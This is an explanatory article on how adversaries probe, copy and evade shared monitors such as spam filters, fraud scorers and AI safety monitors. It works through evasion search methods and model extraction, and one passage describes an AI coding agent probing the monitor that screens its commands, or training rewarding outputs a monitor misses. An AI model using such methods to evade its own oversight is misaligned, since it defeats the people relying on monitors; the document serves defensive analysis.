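# How adversaries probe and learn the boundaries of widely shared AI monitors

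## Monitors, decision boundaries and the effect of sharing one

A monitor is a model or set of rules that judges inputs or actions and flags or blocks suspicious ones. Email providers run monitors on incoming messages, antivirus companies on files, payment companies on card charges, and AI developers on what people ask a chatbot or what an AI agent is about to do. Adversaries have tried to evade monitors since the first spam filters, and the contest between them and defenders gave rise to the field of adversarial machine learning. Much of this research assumes one attacker facing one model. In practice, many institutions buy the same monitor or build theirs from the same parts, so what an adversary learns about one may also apply to the others. Evidence on how often it does, and on what defenders can do about it, is scattered across theory, laboratory experiments and decades of experience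 with spam, malware and fraud.

### From score to verdict

Spam filters are the easiest monitors to see inside. Rspamd, an open-source filter for mail servers, runs a long list of checks on each message and adds up the weights of those that match. Rspamd's *Configuration fundamentals* lists the default weights. Suppose the filter's statistical classifier rates a message as spam with maximum confidence, which adds 5.1 points, and the message also lacks an identifier (2.5 points) and a date (1 point). Its total is 8.6. Rspamd compares this score with several thresholds. At 4 points it can ask an unfamiliar sender's server to try again later, at 6 it marks the message as spam, and at 15 it refuses delivery. A message that scores 8.6 therefore usually goes to the spam folder. If the sender adds an identifier and a date without changing the advertisement's text, the message scores 5.1 and reaches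 the inbox, at worst after a retry.

An institution that dislikes this result can lower the threshold, but legitimate mail also collects points, and some of it scores as high as some spam. *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (jmason.ie, 2008) gives error rates measured by the developers of SpamAssassin, another open-source filter. At the default threshold of 5 points, the filter missed 1.49% of spam and wrongly flagged 0.06% of legitimate mail. At 4 points, it missed 0.91% and wrongly flagged 0.15%. At 3 points, it missed 0.26% and wrongly flagged 0.43%. The developers kept the default at 5 because they considered losing a legitimate message much worse than letting a spam message into the inbox.

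The pressure to be lenient grows when harmful inputs are rare. The payment company Stripe runs a fraud monitor called Radar, and Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about 1 payment in 1,000 and the share of legitimate payments that Radar wrongly blocks at 0.1%. A million payments would then include about 1,000 frauds and 999 legitimate payments that Radar blocks. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be mistakes. An older Stripe guide for card issuers, since withdrawn, reports weaker results for a related tool. Its strictest setting caught 25–30% of fraud, and only 10–15% of the charges it flagged were fraudulent. The most lenient setting roughly reversed those two figures. A monitor lenient enough for people to accept lets some harmful inputs through, and adversaries try to find out which ones.

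### Probes and what comes back

A monitor's decision boundary is the line between the inputs it accepts and those it flags. In the spam example, the boundary is a score of 6, and messages that score 6 or more are flagged. Evasion means changing a harmful input so that the monitor accepts it but it still does its harm.

In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik treats evading a monitor as an optimisation problem. Let *f* be the monitor, *x* the harmful input and *δ* the change. The adversary looks for a *δ* that makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) "benign" while keeping the cost of the change, *c*(*δ*), at or below a limit *ε*. In another version, the adversary looks for the change with the lowest cost that evades the monitor. The cost function represents everything that limits the adversary in practice. For instance, a malware author cannot remove the code that does the damage. Researchers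 mostly replace this function with the geometric distance between the original input and the changed one, which Vorobeychik notes is widely known to miss the real constraints. An experiment can therefore report a successful evasion that no criminal could use, or overlook a large change that would have worked.

An adversary who does not know a monitor's inner workings can still send it inputs and observe how it responds. Each such input is a probe (most papers write "query"), and whatever the adversary learns from it is feedback. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls attacks of this kind the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. With enough feedback, the adversary can attempt extraction, which means building a copy of the monitor from its responses. The copy is one kind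 of surrogate, a model the adversary owns and uses in place of the real one. The adversary can attack a surrogate in private, as often as needed and with full knowledge of its parameters, and then try the result on the target. An evasion found on one model transfers if it also succeeds on another. Vassilev and colleagues note that some researchers train surrogates on the target's responses, while others train several models without probing the target.

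How fast an adversary learns the boundary depends on the feedback, which ranges from a full score to nothing at all. A full score is the most useful, because it shows after every small change whether the input has moved towards the boundary or away from it. A bare verdict shows only which side of the boundary the input fell on. A delayed verdict is less useful still, because the adversary must either wait for it before the next informed attempt or carry on without it. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains that a card decline comes at once, whereas a bank debit can appear to succeed and be returned days later.

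One monitor can give several kinds of feedback at the same time, depending on the adversary's access. When Rspamd refuses a message, the sending server receives the refusal immediately. When it only marks the message as spam, delivery goes through as usual, and the sender cannot tell whether the message reached the inbox or the spam folder without a mailbox behind the same filter. Anyone can also install Rspamd and read the full score, check by check, though the statistical classifier learns from each site's own mail and will not be quite the same. A private installation is therefore probably a good surrogate for the target's filter.

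In payments, sellers see more of a fraud monitor's output than buyers do. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a risk score from 0 to 99, which sellers on certain plans can read along with a stated reason for the outcome. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more. Someone trying a stolen card at checkout sees little more than a failed payment, but a fraudster registered as a seller on one of those plans could read the score. Stripe also alters the reported score for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform, so the scores sellers see contain a little noise.

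### Three ways of sharing

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers, such as employers and lenders, rely on the same algorithm. They proved that the group's decisions can get worse overall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for each decision-maker alone. This can happen without a shock or an adversary. The term "monoculture" now covers several arrangements, some more useful to an adversary than others.

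In the simplest case, institutions all use the same model. Stripe's Radar, for example, scores payments for all the businesses on Stripe's network and learns from their data. Each business can choose a more or less cautious setting, which moves the blocking threshold. If two businesses differ only in their threshold, their boundaries are nested, so a payment that gets past the stricter one also gets past the other. An adversary who learns how to lower a payment's score therefore learns something about every business on the network.

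Institutions may instead run separate models built from common components, such as the same training data or pretrained base model. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed that shared components make outcomes more alike, so that the same individuals are rejected everywhere. On benchmarks from fairness research, sharing training data reliably had this effect, more strongly for individuals than for groups. The errors in those benchmarks are accidental, though, and two models that agree on ordinary cases can still disagree on an input built to deceive one of them.

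In the third arrangement, sites copy verdicts. By default, Rspamd sends fingerprints of message parts to a public store and adds 12 points if one matches the store's blocklist, twice the score needed to send a message to the spam folder. The sites that use the list don't need to have anything else in common. Copying verdicts mostly helps defenders, since a listed message becomes useless at every site that uses the list. It becomes a weakness if institutions treat absence from the list as clearance, because they then copy its omissions too.

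Institutions have sound reasons to share a monitor. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) observes that few have the resources to build their own automated system. A vendor that sees many customers' data can also train a better model than most of those customers could. However, using a variety of models need not always reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about particular cases. Researchers have measured how alike separately run models are, with varying results.

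*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture is bad. It warns against relying on a quick analogy with crops and pests, and doubts that a single algorithm raises the risk of the same people being shut out everywhere. The objection is fair for hiring, where nobody searches for shared errors, but adversaries do search for a monitor's errors and can exploit the same one repeatedly.

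### The arithmetic of one boundary and twenty

Suppose finding an evasion costs an adversary 50,000 in labour, accounts and failed attempts, and each institution yields 2,000 before it closes the hole. Attacking a single institution would lose the adversary 48,000. If a hundred institutions share one boundary, the same evasion brings in 200,000, a profit of 150,000. Each institution could correctly reason that nobody would spend 50,000 to rob it alone of 2,000, and still lose the money because it shares a boundary with the others.

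If the hundred institutions use twenty unrelated boundaries, with five institutions sharing each, an adversary who finds one boundary earns 10,000 but takes a net loss of 40,000. Finding all twenty would lose the adversary 800,000 in total.

In general, the profit from one search is *nv* − *C*, where *n* is the number of institutions the evasion works against, *v* is the yield from each, and *C* is the cost of the search. The adversary breaks even when *n* = *C*/*v*, which is 25 in this example.

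| Unrelated boundaries | Institutions behind each | Earned per evasion | Profit per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 25 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 40,000 | −10,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 10,000 | −40,000 |

Five boundaries would already do, and twenty leave a wide margin.

Similar reasoning appears in the economics of cybercrime. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from attacks that take effort for each victim. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* adds that criminals who make a living from ordinary internet users must expect a profit, and many technically possible attacks are never profitable. Fixed costs also appear to affect which attacks criminals prepare. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021), the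 large initial expense of developing an exploit leads mass attackers to delay new ones and use only one vulnerability per software version. Such an attacker would want to target a decision boundary that a great many institutions share.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of where a real group of models falls between the extremes. The measure is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the group, divided by the group's size. For the whole of the invented hundred, it is 0.01 with one boundary and 0.20 with twenty. In a real pool of eight language models, the estimated number of attacks needed to break all eight averaged 5.4, and fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained the models on a common teacher's outputs. These attacks made chatbots give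 harmful answers, so the figures do not apply directly to monitors.

The reassuring result for twenty boundaries depends first on the assumption that an evasion found on one boundary won't work on any other. If it also works on four of the other nineteen, it works at 25 institutions in total and the adversary breaks even. If it works on five of the others, the adversary makes a profit.

The example also assumes that every institution would yield the same amount. A bank that would yield 60,000 by itself is worth a separate search, however unusual its monitor. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker* makes the related point that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs value to be visible and concentrated among a few victims.

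The example assumes that repair is slow. A shared monitor has an advantage in repair, because the vendor can fix the flaw for all hundred customers at once. If the vendor fixes it after ten customers have lost money, the adversary has earned 20,000 and made a net loss of 30,000. Institutions with their own monitors have to notice the problem and fix it themselves, or hear about it from another institution.

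The cost of the search matters as much as any of these. If each search costs 5,000 instead of 50,000, the adversary makes a profit of 5,000 on each of the twenty boundaries, so variety makes the attack take longer but doesn't make it unprofitable.

### Two adversaries

The adversary in this example is a person or group outside the institution who sends in messages, files or payments and watches what happens to them. Each probe uses up something, if only an account or payment card that gets blocked, and risks drawing attention. When the expected gain no longer justifies these losses and risks, the adversary can move to another target.

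An AI system can also be the adversary of the monitor that watches it. For example, a second model may screen a coding agent's commands before they run. The agent is already inside the institution, and it has no initial outlay of 50,000 to recover. Every command it proposes acts as a probe, and every refusal is feedback, whether or not the agent is trying to learn. It is limited by how many attempts it gets before somebody takes a look, and by whether anything it learns carries over to later sessions or other copies. Copies of one agent may work at hundreds of institutions behind the same monitor, in which case the agents are a monoculture as well as the monitors. If agent and monitor descend from the same base model, the agent may also be a passable surrogate for its own monitor.

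The search may even happen during training, before the agent starts work. If developers reward a model for outputs that a monitor accepts, training will also favour harmful outputs that the monitor misses. This can happen without the developers or the model intending to evade the monitor.

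## What theory says about the number of probes an evasion needs

The effort an evasion takes depends largely on how many probes the adversary needs. Theorists have been proving limits on that number since 2005. Simple monitors can be evaded with surprisingly few probes. When institutions share a monitor, each one sees less of the search. The results for monitors with irregular boundaries are weaker and harder to apply.

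### The reverse-engineering problem

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek posed the problem that most later work builds on, which they called adversarial classifier reverse engineering. A classifier is any model that sorts inputs into classes, and a monitor is a classifier with two classes. The adversary has an ideal input, such as the email that makes the best sales pitch, but the monitor flags it. The adversary also has one input that the monitor accepts, such as an ordinary email, and can send any other input as a probe to see whether the monitor flags it.

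In the simplest version of the cost function, each feature has a price per unit of change and the prices add up:

cost(*x*) = Σ *cᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *x*\**ᵢ*|

Here *x*\* is the ideal input and *cᵢ* is the penalty for changing feature *i* by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement would carry a higher penalty than removing most other words. The adversary wants an accepted input whose total penalty is at most *k* times the lowest of any accepted input. The adversary already has an ordinary email that passes the monitor, so the difficulty is finding a message that passes and still sells the product.

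Lowd and Meek count the problem as solved for a family of monitors if some method always reaches the goal with polynomially many probes. This means the number of probes grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features (and of the length of the description of the monitor and the starting inputs). If it grows with the square, 10 features need about 100 probes and 100 features about 10,000. If it grows exponentially, doubling with every extra feature, 10 features need about 1,000 probes and 100 features about 10³⁰. Polynomial growth can still make an attack impractical. For example, if the number of probes grows with the fifth power, 1,000 features would need about 10¹⁵ probes.

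### A linear monitor, step by step

A linear monitor adds up weighted features and flags totals above a threshold, much as Rspamd does with its checks. For example, a monitor with three features might compute 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* and flag anything above 5. The adversary's ideal input is (2, 1, 1), which scores 9. The adversary doesn't know the weights or the threshold, only that (0, 0, 0) passes and that higher values look more suspicious. Features can take any value, including negative ones, and each unit of change from the ideal input makes it less useful to the adversary by the same amount, whichever feature changes.

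Lowd and Meek's method starts with the flagged input and changes one feature at a time to match the accepted input until the verdict flips. Setting *a* to 0 gives (0, 1, 1), which scores 3 and passes, so *a* affects the verdict.

The adversary then searches for the boundary along *a* by repeatedly halving the range. The monitor flags *a* = 2 and accepts *a* = 0, so the next probe is *a* = 1. The monitor flags that too, so the crossing lies between 0 and 1, and the next probe is 0.5. Eight probes shrink the range from 2 to less than 0.01 and leave the adversary with an accepted input at *a* = 0.664, just below the true crossing at two-thirds.

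To compare the features, the adversary lowers *a* by one more unit and then raises *b* until the monitor flags the input again. *b* has to rise by about 1.5 units, so a unit of *b* counts for two-thirds as much as a unit of *a*. The same search along *c* takes about 3 units. In both searches, the adversary doubles the step until it overshoots and then halves the range.

| Search | Probes | Finding |
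|---|---|---|
| Find a feature that matters | 1 | *a* |
| Locate the boundary along *a* | 8 | crossing near 0.664 |
| Compare *b* with *a* | 2 doubling, 7 halving | 1.5 units of *b* offset one of *a* |
| Compare *c* with *a* | 3 doubling, 8 halving | 3 units of *c* offset one of *a* |

After 29 probes, the adversary knows that the weights are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. The lowest-cost evasion of a linear monitor changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because changing any other feature moves the score less for the same cost. Here that feature is *a*, and lowering it from 2 to two-thirds costs 1.33. Changing only *b* would cost 2, and changing only *c* would cost 4. The input the adversary found costs 1.336, about 0.2% above the minimum. If a unit of *a* cost 4 instead of 1, changing *b* would cost least.

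Making the result ten times more precise adds only three or four probes to each search. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any linear monitor with continuous features and costs that add up in this way, the adversary can use polynomially many probes to find an evasion whose cost is within a factor of 1 + *ε* of the minimum, for any *ε* above zero.

An adversary who only wants the smallest change that evades the monitor can skip many of these probes. After lowering *a* by the extra unit, one probe with *b* raised by one unit still passes, so *b* weighs less than *a* and cannot be the best feature to change. One more probe rules out *c*. The total falls to 11, and the adversary never learns the exact weights of *b* and *c*.

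### Features that are present or absent

Halving doesn't work for many features of an email because they cannot change gradually. A word, for example, is either there or not. Such features also make the problem harder in one respect. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given one can ever affect a linear monitor's verdict is NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known.

The adversary can manage without that knowledge. If every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek's method finds an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes from the ideal advertisement. It starts from the ordinary email and lists every difference from the advertisement. It undoes any unnecessary difference, then tries to replace two differences with a single new one. Each success leaves one fewer change, and the search stops when no such move gets past the monitor.

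The factor of two comes from the second kind of move. Suppose the search has stopped, but some accepted message has fewer than half as many changes as the adversary's. The most helpful change in that message must then help more than the two least helpful changes in the adversary's message combined. Replacing those two changes with it would have produced another accepted message, so the search would not have stopped.

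The number of probes is polynomial but can still be large. With 20 changes and 1,000 other words to try, testing every pair of changes against every word takes 190,000 probes per round. Lowd and Meek noticed that if the adversary groups the 20 changes into ten pairs, at least one pair must be average or worse, which is enough for the argument. Testing only those ten pairs takes 10,000 probes per round. In their tests on spam filters, the search also came closer to the minimum than guaranteed.

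Some monitors cannot be searched efficiently by any method. Lowd and Meek describe one that accepts only two inputs, a less useful one that the adversary already has and a more useful one that it wants. Verdicts on other inputs don't help the adversary find the second, so with 40 yes-or-no features it may have to try about a trillion combinations. A strict allow-list comes close to this, but few institutions could tolerate its false alarms.

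### Evading without learning the boundary

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to a much larger family of monitors. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball or a box. A monitor is convex-inducing if its flagged region or its accepted region is convex. For a linear monitor, both regions are convex. An anomaly detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour is also convex-inducing, since its accepted region is a ball.

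If the flagged region is convex, a few probes can rule out many evasions at once. In the three-feature example, the adversary can test whether any evasion costs 1 or less by moving each feature, one at a time, up and down by one unit. The six probes score 6, 12, 7, 11, 8 and 10, so the monitor flags them all. Every input within a cost of 1 is a weighted average of these six, and a convex region contains all weighted averages of its points, so none of those inputs can pass. The input (0, 1, 1), at a cost of 2, does pass. The lowest-cost evasion therefore costs more than 1 and at most 2, and the adversary can narrow that range by repeating the test at costs in between.

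Each test takes at most 2*D* probes, where *D* is the number of features, and the search needs *L* tests. *L* is usually small. If the adversary knows the minimum cost only to within a factor of 1,000 and wants it to within 1%, ten tests are enough. For a monitor with 1,000 features, ten tests take at most 20,000 probes. Nelson and colleagues also give a refined search that follows one feature for several steps before checking the others. By their formula, it needs at most about 16,000 probes. They proved that in the worst case any method needs at least as many probes as the larger of *D* and *L*, here 1,000.

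Learning the whole boundary is a separate problem. *Learning convex bodies is hard* (Rademacher and Goyal, 2009) proves that learning a convex region from random samples takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of dimensions. For learning by probes, the paper cites an older result on estimating volume, which implies that deterministic methods need exponentially many probes. That argument does not cover methods that make random choices. Even for regions with a limited number of flat sides, the upper limit on probes for the method in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, although fewer may suffice.

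An adversary who only wants to evade the monitor avoids this difficulty, because one good input is enough. After a few thousand probes, many different monitors might still be consistent with the answers. Nelson and colleagues explain that the adversary can stop as soon as one input would be a near-optimal evasion of all of them, however much they disagree about other inputs. Even if nobody could copy the monitor in full, that gives the defender little assurance against evasion.

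The result depends on how distance from the ideal input is measured. If it is straight-line distance and the flagged region is convex, the number of probes grows exponentially with the number of features. By Nelson and colleagues' formula, getting within 10% of the minimum distance with only 20 features takes at least 7 million probes in the worst case. An adversary who accepts a larger distance needs fewer probes. With 100 features, the simple search along 200 directions still finds an evasion within about ten times the minimum distance. Many criminals would probably accept that if the changed input still served their purpose.

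Searches also take more probes when the convex region is the accepted one, as with the anomaly detector. The evasion closest to the ideal input may then need changes to several features at once, so probes that change one feature at a time can miss it. Nelson and colleagues used an existing method that takes random walks inside the accepted region to find its approximate centre, then cuts away the side further from the ideal input. Each cut removes about a third of the volume or more, but the total number of probes grows with *D*⁵. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (2017) reduced this to roughly *D*², which for 1,000 features means about a million probes instead of 10¹⁵, ignoring constants and logarithms.

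There is little room for further improvement. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) proved that about *D*²/log² *D* probes are necessary in the worst case, even for randomized methods that only need to come within a fixed multiple of the minimum cost. The proof uses linear cost functions, so the bound applies to the general problem but not necessarily to every cost function an adversary might have. According to these results, a monitor that describes normal behaviour and flags the rest can take considerably more probes to search than one that describes a single kind of bad behaviour.

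### Dividing the probes among institutions

These theorems concern one adversary and one monitor, but the effect of sharing a monitor is simple to calculate. If *N* institutions run the same monitor with the same threshold, a verdict from any of them is equally useful to the adversary. The adversary can therefore divide *Q* probes evenly among them, so that each institution sees only *Q*/*N*. If a search takes 20,000 probes and is spread over 100 institutions, each sees 200.

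Suppose every institution starts an investigation after 500 suspicious probes. A single institution with its own monitor would notice a search of 20,000 probes when it was 2.5% complete, but if the adversary divided the search evenly among a hundred institutions that share a monitor, each would receive 200 probes and none would investigate. In general, an adversary who divides *Q* probes evenly among *N* institutions stays within a limit of *T* probes per institution if *N* is at least *Q*/*T*, which is 40 in this case. The division hides the search only if the institutions count separately, because a vendor that processes the traffic of all hundred could see all 20,000 probes.

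More institutions also make the search faster, up to a point. Probes along different features don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, as Lowd and Meek's poster for *Adversarial Learning* recommends. But each halving step depends on the verdict from the previous one. If verdicts take a day to arrive, ten successive tests take ten days however many institutions are involved.

Setting different thresholds on a shared monitor adds little protection, because the weights stay the same. In the three-feature example, if an institution used a threshold of 4 instead of 5, the adversary would need eight more probes along *a* to find the new crossing at one-third.

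The type of feedback matters far more. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out that if a linear monitor with *D* features reveals its score, an adversary can work out its whole formula with *D* + 1 probes. In the example, the inputs (2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0) score 9, 6, 7 and 8. The differences from the first score are 3, 2 and 1, which are the weights. With 1,000 features, the adversary needs 1,001 probes instead of up to 20,000.

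An adversary can run the search wherever it is cheapest and use the result everywhere else. The search therefore costs the lowest value of *qᵢpᵢ* among the institutions, where *qᵢ* is the number of probes needed with the feedback that institution *i* gives and *pᵢ* is the cost of each probe there in accounts, cards and risk. Suppose 99 institutions return only verdicts, at a cost of 2 per probe, and one shows scores but is stricter about accounts, so each probe costs 5. Searching at one of the 99 takes 20,000 probes and costs 40,000, while searching at the hundredth takes 1,001 probes and costs 5,005. If each institution yields 2,000, the adversary breaks even after robbing three institutions instead of twenty.

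The institution that shows scores determines how many probes an attacker needs to evade the shared monitor at all the others. It may have good reasons to show them, such as helping honest sellers understand why a payment was refused. It bears only its own share of the losses, so it has little incentive to stop.

### Where the assumptions fail

The guarantees assume that probing has no drawbacks for the adversary. In practice each probe risks raising suspicion, and Nelson and colleagues note that adversaries open several accounts or slow down to avoid it. The search used against convex-inducing monitors is also easy to notice, because all its probes surround the input the adversary most wants to send. A defender who spots the probes can guess what that input is.

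The monitor's answers must also be reliable, because a single wrong answer can mislead a halving search. If the monitor in the example mistakenly accepted *a* = 1 at the first halving, the adversary would spend the remaining probes between 1 and 2 and finish near *a* = 1, which the monitor normally flags. Repeating each probe and taking the majority verdict corrects occasional errors but takes a few times as many probes. Monitors that deliberately randomise their verdicts are harder to handle.

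All of these searches also assume that the monitor stays the same. Lowd and Meek ended by asking whether knowing how to defeat a classifier today would be of any use tomorrow. If the institution retrains its monitor halfway through a search, the boundary may move outside the range the adversary has narrowed it to. But retraining on the probes is risky because many of them are harmless inputs from the accepted side of the boundary. Nelson and colleagues warn that a defender who labels all the probes malicious will teach the monitor to flag legitimate inputs.

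The assumption that adversaries can change features at will may be the least realistic. A monitor works from numbers computed from an email or a payment, and the adversary has to construct a real email or payment that produces the desired numbers, which is sometimes impossible. If the three features in the example are counts, which cannot fall below zero, and the adversary cannot change *a*, then removing *b* and *c* entirely still leaves a score of 6, so no evasion exists, however many probes the adversary sends.

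Partial limits on how far a feature can change can also mislead the search. Suppose the adversary can lower *a* to 1 but no further. If it changes one feature at a time, the lowest scores it can reach are 6, 7 and 8, so the monitor flags every such probe. But (1, 0.5, 1) scores exactly 5 and passes, at a cost of 1.5. The usable evasions form a convex region bounded by both the monitor and the practical limits, so the adversary needs the kind of search that takes more probes. Completely fixed features cause less trouble for the simple search, since the adversary can leave them out. Features that cost nothing to change are harder to handle, because a zero-cost evasion might lie arbitrarily far away.

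### Monitors with irregular boundaries

Modern monitors often use neural networks, and in general neither side of a network's boundary is convex. A search along a few lines could miss a small pocket of accepted inputs right next to the input the adversary would ideally send. An evasion is near-optimal if it is almost as close to that ideal input as any accepted input is. Nelson and colleagues thought it impossible to guarantee finding near-optimal evasions for monitors with disconnected regions, unless the adversary can exploit some known structure. But an evasion can be useful to the adversary even if it is far from optimal. Current attacks on neural networks that use only the monitor's verdicts look for a direction in which the boundary is close and keep improving it. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) analyses how quickly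 such a search converges and proposes a faster version, although a fast local search can still settle on an evasion that is not optimal.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved without assuming convexity that if a defender can efficiently learn a monitor from data, an adversary can efficiently learn a copy of it from its verdicts. The adversary runs the same kind of learning method, using those verdicts as labels. The adversary's task is in one way easier than the defender's, because the monitor's own rule fits those labels perfectly, while there may be no available rule that perfectly separates good inputs from bad.

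Vorobeychik and Li's theorem covers only families of monitors that a defender can learn efficiently. The family of all convex regions is too rich to learn efficiently, so the theorem doesn't contradict the result that learning a convex region can take exponentially many samples. A boundary too complicated for the adversary to learn from examples would generally have been too complicated for the defender to learn as well.

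The theorem covers the copy's accuracy only on inputs the monitor ordinarily sees. A copy that agrees with the monitor on 99.9% of ordinary email may still be wrong about the unusual messages an adversary would build to evade the monitor. The adversary would have to test messages that evade the copy against the real monitor, which takes more probes.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a minimum number of probes that applies to boundaries of any shape. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the training method but not the training data. Since each verdict is a yes or a no, *q* probes can distinguish at most 2^*q* cases, so an attack requires more probes when the boundary is harder to predict. For example, if no single plan of attack works against more than one in a million of the monitors that training might have produced, the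 adversary needs about 20 probes to choose the right plan with 99% reliability.

The number of probes an adversary needs can depend heavily on how the monitor was trained. On a toy task with two parallel lines of data points, Głuch and Urbanke proved that an adversary facing a nearest-neighbour monitor, which copies the label of the most similar training example, needs a number of probes proportional to the size of the training set. Each part of the monitor's boundary depends on a few nearby examples, so what the adversary learns in one place helps little elsewhere. If the defender instead fits a straight line to the same data, the adversary can find that line with two halving searches, regardless of how much data the defender used.

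Their measure of success is stricter than most adversaries need. The attack has to work on at least half as many inputs as it would with full knowledge of the monitor, whereas a fraudster may need only one kind of payment to pass. The minimum number of probes also applies only if the training data stays secret. If training involves no randomness and the adversary has the data, the adversary can rebuild the monitor and find evasions without sending any probes. One leak of the data therefore removes the protection for every institution that shares the monitor.

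## Laboratory experiments on copying classifiers and searching for accepted inputs

Researchers have attacked working classifiers in two ways and counted the probes each attack took. In extraction, they used the classifier's answers to build a copy of it. In direct search, they looked for an input the classifier would accept, without building a copy. Successful attacks took from a few hundred to millions of probes, depending largely on the feedback the classifier gave.

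### Three goals for a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals of extraction. An accurate copy gives correct answers, a high-fidelity copy gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes, and a functionally equivalent copy matches the original's output on every possible input.

Suppose a fraud monitor judges 95% of payments correctly, and so does a copy of it. The two agree on every payment if they make the same mistakes, but on only 90% if their mistakes never coincide. Either copy would serve a rival company that wants to sell fraud detection equally well, but a fraudster needs the one that makes the same mistakes, because those mistakes include the frauds that the monitor approves.

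A copy that usually agrees with the monitor can still mislead the fraudster. If the monitor flags 2 payments in 1,000, a copy that accepts every payment agrees with it 99.8% of the time but can't identify any of the payments the monitor would flag.

### Copying a model from its scores

A logistic model is a linear monitor that turns its weighted total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w_d x_d* + *b*))

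The *x* values are the features, the *w* values are their weights, and *b* is a constant. The probability follows a curve, so the adversary can't simply subtract one score from another to get a weight, as with a plain total. Taking the logarithm of the odds straightens the curve:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w_d x_d* + *b*

The adversary chose the features and has just read *p*, so the only unknowns are the *d* weights and *b*. Each probe supplies one equation, and *d* + 1 equations are enough to find *d* + 1 unknowns. With two features, three probes could go like this:

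| Probe | Reported probability | Log-odds | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | *w*₂ = 0.5 |

The adversary now has a functionally equivalent copy. The probes have to be independent of one another, because if the third had been (2, 0), it would only have confirmed *w*₁ and left *w*₂ unknown.

Rounding the probabilities gives the defender limited help, because the adversary can pick probes that score in the middle of the range, where rounding causes little error. Rounded to two decimals, the first answer becomes 0.27, which shifts the estimate of *b* by about 0.005. The error is larger for extreme probabilities. A log-odds of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.9933, which rounds to 0.99 and gives an estimate of 4.6.

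Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, which reported the first extraction attacks on commercial prediction services. Amazon and BigML trained models on customers' data and returned predictions with confidence scores. On Amazon's service, the researchers copied a logistic model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 probes, and one that predicted income from census data with 1,485. On BigML's, they copied two decision trees with 1,150 and 4,013 probes. All four copies were equivalent to the originals. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by a series of tests, and all inputs in a group get the same score. The researchers could therefore tell from the score which group a probe had landed in, and they varied the features to find where each group ended.

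The researchers also tried the obvious countermeasure of returning verdicts without scores. They still got close copies, but needed up to about a hundred times as many probes.

### Copying a neural network from its verdicts

Researchers long needed a neural network's precise output scores to recover its weights. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2025), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues recovered weights using only the network's final labels. They extracted nearly a million parameters from an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. A label-only method from the year before had worked only on networks with up to four neurons.

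The attack exploits the shape of the boundary. In the type of network studied, each neuron is either off or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so the boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. By tracing the boundary with probes and measuring the bends, the adversary can work out the weights of the neuron that causes each bend.

This shows that an adversary can recover a neural network's weights even if it reveals only verdicts. The attack doesn't yet threaten most deployed monitors, because the network was small by current standards and the adversary had to place probes on the boundary very precisely. An adversary can adjust the numbers in a laboratory image file that finely, but a spammer can't change the words of an email by such tiny amounts.

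### Distillation campaigns

Companies can usually copy a large language model without its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. AI companies now also report that competitors are running very large campaigns to distill their models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns against Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic attributes them to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly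 half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

A later account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), reports larger volumes:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
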